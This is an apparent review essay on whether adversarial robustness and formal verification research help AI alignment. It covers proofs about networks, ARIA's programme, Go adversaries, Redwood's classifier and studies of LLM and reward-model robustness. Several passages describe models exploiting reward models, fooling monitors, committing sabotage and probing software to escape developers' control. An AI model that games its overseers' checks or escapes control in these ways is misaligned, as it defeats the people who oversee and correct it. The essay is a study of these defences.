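One proposal was to use a model of the overseer as the specification. Developers would have to train this model to predict the overseer's judgments, and its predictions might be wrong. But it would never have to run in the finished product, so it could be far too slow for everyday use, and allowing it to be slow might make it easier to get right. Developers would then try to prove that the faster model they deploy never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic.

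Amplification could produce trusted overseers in stages. If developers had a reliable model of one person's judgment, they could amplify it into a stronger overseer, use that overseer to verify a more capable model, and repeat. The process would depend on its starting point. Christiano suggested beginning with a small range of questions or a weaker model, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

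He also suggested doing without a specification by giving an adversary an easier task. Showing directly that a model has no bad inputs would mean checking every input, which would take impossibly long. A proof can be shorter because it rules out a wider range of attacks, including some that no real input could produce. In the sum-and-difference example above, the interval method's upper limit of 4 requires $x_2$ to be 1 for the sum and −1 for the difference. If even an adversary with this impossible freedom can't cause a failure, no real input can. Christiano proposed extending a learned catastrophe detector to judge such impossible cases, then training an adversary to defeat it. The result would be statistical evidence rather than proof, because both the detector and the adversary could make mistakes.

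Shah replied that specification seemed to be a "deal-breaker" for verification on its own. Passing guarantees from one model to another might work in theory, but most verification methods assume that checking the specification is fast and takes almost no compute, and consulting a model of an overseer would take a lot. Christiano answered that the overseer model's compute should be judged relative to that of the model under test. If the overseer model takes only somewhat more compute to run, verification should take only somewhat more too.

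Shah accepted this but expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, with the gap growing as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano wasn't convinced this was true in general. He thought verification might require little extra computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the task uses almost all of a model's capacity. By "easy" he meant, for example, that a random model has the property, or that every model has a close neighbour that does.

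Image classifiers suggest that these two kinds of "easy" are very different. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust to pixel noise, so robustness alone is easy to achieve. Yet Kaulen's network with guarantees at 8/255 misclassified 43% of unaltered images, compared with 17% for Gowal's ordinary network. Christiano's hope therefore depends mostly on whether there is a safe model close to a capable one. Such a model may be more likely to exist for malign failures than for pixel noise, since a model should be able to do its job well without being able to turn against its overseer.

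### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes one approach to formal verification that turns some of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verifies that code. This avoids having to analyse a huge network directly, but the code would capture only part of the network's knowledge. For example, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how people recognise their mothers.

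Another reason for optimism is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A large, untrusted AI could design a controller for a power grid and search for a proof that the controller is safe. A small, trusted program could then check the proof, so the size of the AI would hardly matter. Dalrymple also argued that a proof checker would be harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

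Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme along these lines, directed by Dalrymple. ARIA hoped to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions. It later stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

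Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to verification tools instead. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme no longer relies on gatekeepers becoming a condition for deploying powerful AI, though neither change shows that the original design was technically impossible. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

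Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, thought those assumptions undermined many of the larger claims. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that using a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He preferred that researchers spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough to say what such a proof would have to contain, and Hatfield-Dodds thought they would first need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

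This objection is strongest where the science is incomplete. Engineers have much better equations for a power grid than biologists have for the effects of an unknown piece of DNA, so guarantees about a grid controller could be useful. Verifying an AGI that works across society would require a world model that includes people, who are far harder to model than power grids or DNA.

Hatfield-Dodds also considered model weights "completely intractable" to reason about, even in a small model with a few billion parameters. The competition results support his view about size, as well as a more technical complaint that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that the order of the calculations could change the verdict.

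### Proofs about ordinary software

Ordinary programs are a more promising target for proofs than neural networks. Dalrymple told ARIA that HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. He thought AI might let engineers do this work faster and more cheaply. The need for it is also growing. According to Ammann, AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and the ability to check it has not kept pace.

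Programmers can define many kinds of bug precisely. A memory error, for instance, occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and much the same definition works for thousands of programs. Programmers also divide their work into parts with known purposes, so they can build a proof piece by piece. Neither advantage applies to proving that a trained network behaves acceptably. Engineers could perhaps prove that the software running a language model multiplies its matrices correctly and never reads the wrong part of memory, but the proof would hold for any weights, including those of a model trained to give lethal advice.

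Such proofs can still limit what a dangerous model is able to do. A model trying to escape its developers' control may look for flaws in the software that restricts its access to files, networks or its own weights, and verified software would have fewer flaws. Dalrymple's leading idea for the new ARIA programme was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which would also help protect them from people who use AI to attack them. But a firewall can't stop a model from misusing access that its operators deliberately gave it.

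Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but doubted that it could replace generally capable AI. Handwritten rules won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems and still face the risks. He also thought it would be hard to keep AI as a mere tool, because anyone can ask it what to do next and have a short program carry out each answer.

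## Has adversarial robustness research helped alignment?

Formal proofs still cover so little of a large model that the value of this research for alignment depends mostly on adversarial testing and training. Some sceptics thought companies would do that work even without pressure from people worried about AGI. Others thought researchers had spent years defending image classifiers against a kind of attack that real attackers rarely need.

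### Would industry do the work anyway?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) scored fields of research out of 10 by how much they help prevent AI from posing extinction-level risks to humanity. He gave 1 to out-of-distribution robustness, which deals with systems whose surroundings change after training or testing, and 8 to interpretability.

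That category only partly overlaps with the work of Kohli's team. The search for mazes that defeat an agent fits it well. Calculated pixel noise fits less well because it is an attack rather than a change of surroundings. Critch's account of the field doesn't mention formal verification, and none of the papers he listed as good examples came from the team.

Critch expected progress in robustness mostly to help companies deploy AI sooner. Companies can't sell unreliable products, so they have strong reasons to pay for the research themselves. Critch rated the field's neglect at 5 out of 10 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and predicted 1 by 2030. Critch also thought robustness researchers seldom reflect on how society works, which leaves them "collectively blind" to the consequences of the technology they help build.

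This argument assumes that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches some fixed level. Better methods then bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano replied that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a product is ready when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If it scores 4 for reliability, it needs 6 for speed. If research raises its reliability to 6, the company can release it with a speed of 4, so it arrives earlier and is more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct.

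Neither of them offered evidence about how companies decide. Critch's model seems most plausible for failures that a company can measure before release. It works less well for the rare and unfamiliar failures behind Christiano's worst-case argument, since a company can't hold a product to a standard it doesn't know how to test.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) were also less trusting of incentives. They agreed that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but thought those reasons seldom extend to rare events outside past experience. Competition can also work against robustness. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines and passengers already wanted safe aircraft, but Boeing designed the plane in a hurry to keep up with a rival, and two crashes killed 346 people.

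Shah disagreed with Critch for another reason. Critch wanted researchers to anticipate what the public and governments would demand of AI, and to show that companies could meet those demands. Shah thought robustness was one of the best ways to do this. For example, if people demanded that chatbots never deceive anyone into thinking they are human, researchers would have to work out which behaviours count as deception, train the system to avoid them, and then make sure it avoids them in every situation. The last step is a robustness problem. Shah was also more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with AI, and so didn't share Critch's view of which risks most needed attention.

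### The trouble with tiny changes

A separate complaint came from inside the field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. Few real attackers are limited to changes as slight as the noise added to the sloth. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video while keeping the fight watchable. They don't have to hide their changes, because the viewers are on their side and won't mind if the picture has been cropped.

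Dan Hendrycks, who summarised the paper for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), called it "my favorite paper of the year". He saw small changes to inputs as a simplified problem to work on before moving to realistic ones. He also highlighted the warning that a defence that causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs may leave a system less secure overall, because ordinary inputs are far more common than attacks. Gowal's interval-trained network would do badly by that standard, since it got half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs wrong.

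Small changes might still be worth studying if a defence against them also worked against other distortions. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against five kinds of distortion and tested them with 32 attacks. One kind warps an image as though it were printed on rubber. Training against strong warping made the classifiers better at handling it but worse at handling everything else.

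A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), covers 48 models and adds distortions such as simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means roughly that a network does as well against a distortion as one trained specifically to resist it. The last column below averages the scores for six distortions that were not used in training the network.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against per-pixel changes | Average score against unforeseen distortions |
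|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel changes up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel changes up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Changes limited in overall size | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

A network trained on per-pixel changes scored three times as high on unfamiliar distortions as an ordinary network. But when the researchers raised the limit on those changes from 4 to 32, the network resisted per-pixel attacks better and the unfamiliar distortions worse. A developer who tested only per-pixel attacks would have thought the defence was still improving.

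Shah read the second Kang paper as a call to stop concentrating on small perturbations, and Kohli's team had said something similar in its 2019 post. This counts against much of what the field measured, including most of the team's own image results, but it doesn't show that robustness in a wider sense is unimportant. Hendrycks, who worked on both Kang papers, later put robustness first among the four safety problems in the 2021 paper.

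### Helpers that a model can fool

Robustness is most relevant to alignment in the systems that developers use to train and check other systems. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the main model to score well with it. Training will then push the main model towards any answer that the reward model overrates, even if it overrates only one nonsensical answer in a million, much as Christiano's plan-searching system would exploit a slightly wrong prediction.

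Training against a reward model puts the same pressure on it as an attacker would. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, extended this argument to most of the leading alignment proposals. Nearly all of them rely on a helper system, such as a reward model, an AI that assists a human judge or a tool that searches for hidden aims. If the main model can exploit the helper's mistakes, the proposal fails.

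How likely the main model is to fool its helper depends on what it gains by doing so and how much it can learn about the helper. FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk high for reward models and AI-assisted oversight, because a main model that fools them earns a better score. Imitating human demonstrations seemed safer because there is no score to inflate, but it limits the model to roughly human ability. They rated Christiano's amplification in between, because a model that consults copies of itself has an incentive not to confuse them, but one bad answer could still spread to the rest.

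Tools that only inspect a finished model also looked fairly safe, but a developer is unlikely to throw away an expensive model because it fails one check. If the developer instead adjusts the training and tries again until the model passes, each attempt is another chance for training to produce something that fools the tool. This danger is close to the one Christiano had warned about.

FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it would never happen. They would count it as solved if attackers couldn't in practice cause a catastrophe, even if attacks still caused smaller losses.

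Even so, they didn't make better robustness their main recommendation. They wrote that the field had already received a lot of attention, "with only modest progress". When images could be changed only very slightly, the best method with guarantees was provably right on 77.8% of ImageNet pictures, while the best ordinary classifier was right on 91% of unaltered ones. When the permitted change was three times as large, but still invisible, the guaranteed figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet, an early neural network, had scored on unaltered images in 2012.

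FAR.AI's researchers were more excited about fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when helper models, such as reward models, have flaws. For example, developers often add a penalty to keep a language model close to its original behaviour while it trains against a reward model. Without the penalty, the language model may drift towards gibberish that the reward model scores highly. The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's flaws, though it doesn't fix them. FAR.AI's case is therefore awkward for robustness research, because it implies that the problem matters a great deal but that working on it directly may not be the best response.

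### Go programs and a story filter

Some hoped that these weaknesses would disappear as systems became more capable. Go was a good test of this because every opponent tries to make the program fail, and the program searches ahead before it moves.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. It won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help.

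Letting KataGo search more gave it only limited protection. One early attack failed when KataGo examined 32 positions before each move. A later one still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million, although about 2,000 is enough for strongly superhuman play. With no further training, the adversary beat two other leading programs only about 3% of the time. But a Go player on the team adapted the strategy to one of them after a few games and then won often.

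Adversarial training didn't remove the weakness either. A new adversary began to win decisively against the original KataGo after 0.3% of KataGo's own training time, and against a version hardened by adversarial training after 6%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences, which were training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

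Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training on language in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier was meant to block every continuation in which someone got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. The team asked people to write passages containing injuries that the classifier missed, paraphrased the successful ones automatically, and built a tool that helped people rewrite passages until the classifier failed to block them. The team then trained the classifier on all of these passages and repeated the process.

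The classifier became harder to fool without losing accuracy on ordinary stories. The average time people needed to find a failure rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it. But a filter that one person can defeat in under an hour is still far from one that never fails, and the experiment did not show how many more rounds would be enough.

In both cases the defence made attacks take more effort. That can help a lot against people, who get bored, run out of money or get banned, but it helps less against a training process that makes millions of attempts automatically.

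### Are language models becoming more robust?

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argued that most of the previous decade's improvised defences had added little measurable progress and were exposed as flawed by later tests. They recommended studying simpler problems, so that researchers could at least tell whether a defence worked. This is in tension with the recommendation of Gilmer and colleagues, who wanted less artificial problems.

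*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contains the most encouraging recent evidence, a study of spam filters built from open language models of different sizes. It measures how much computation adversarial training takes, including the search for bad inputs, to reduce an automated attack's success rate to 10% or less. Bigger models reached this target with less computation relative to their original training. Each round of adversarial training took more computation for them, but they needed fewer examples.

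This result depended on the attack used in training. Models trained against a weaker attack never reached the target, whatever their size. Kang and colleagues saw something similar with images. A 10% success rate may be tolerable for spam but would be useless for preventing catastrophes.

Larger models gain less robustness without adversarial training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to get harmful replies from Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. How much more robust the larger models were depended on the type of attack. The paper also cites earlier findings that extra computation reliably helps the attacker, but a larger model doesn't consistently help the defender. All three models are small by 2026 standards, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

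*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for image models: each tenfold increase in model size cuts the failure rate by about 13 percentage points on average. But the tests were largely random noise, shapes placed over the picture and unusual renderings of objects, and nobody had searched for the versions that would most harm a particular model's performance. The result is therefore better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar inputs than of how they would withstand a determined adversary.

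Extra thinking time is another possible defence. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that more computation while answering can make a model considerably more robust, if training has taught it to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. It also cites concurrent work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when outsiders could see the reasoning or when the model acted autonomously.

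The most direct evidence on FAR.AI's argument is less encouraging. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three strong reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million human or automated comparisons between answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. In one test, which inserts extra sentences into a text, larger models were easier to fool. Three models can't establish a trend, and as far as the researchers knew, none had been adversarially trained. But a better reward model isn't always more robust, and a developer who only replaces the helper with a larger version may gain no robustness.

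### Misuse by people and a model's own aims

Most of the attacks on language models in these studies imitate a person who wants something the developer has forbidden. Resisting that person is a different problem from making sure that a model has no harmful aims of its own. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still sabotage its developer's research. A model with good intentions could also be tricked, and FAR.AI expected governments to try this against any powerful system.

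Adversarial robustness and alignment methods overlap most in the classifiers and monitors used alongside an AI system. A classifier that screens requests has to withstand human users, but a monitor that watches an AI agent's actions may have to withstand the agent itself, which might know far more about the monitor than an outsider does. A classifier's good record against users is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would hold up against an agent.

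*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the same division, treating misuse and misalignment as separate risks. Against misuse, it relies on security, restricted access, monitoring and safeguards within the model. Against misalignment, it proposes using better oversight and "robust training" to build an aligned model, and monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that fails, so the plan includes robustness but doesn't depend on it alone.

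A year later, robustness research was less visible. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the work of the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah had joined since the debates of 2018 and 2019. Its headings include monitoring, interpretability, oversight and alignment evaluations, but none is devoted to robustness. Other teams at Google may well work on it. The closest practical successor to robustness research in the summary is a set of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which the team helped build into Gemini's defences against misuse.

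Several of the team's projects look more like the fault-tolerant approach that FAR.AI preferred. A training method called MONA removes a model's incentive for multi-step cheating, even cheating that the overseer would never have noticed. In its plans for AI control, the team likewise assumes that a model may be misaligned and tries to contain the damage.

The team also tests whether Gemini will commit sabotage when given a realistic opportunity, using situations from actual deployment so that the model is less likely to recognise a test. This is close to the adversarial testing Christiano had hoped for, aimed at harmful intentions rather than mistakes. Shah and Farquhar think it may catch early schemers but would probably miss very competent ones.
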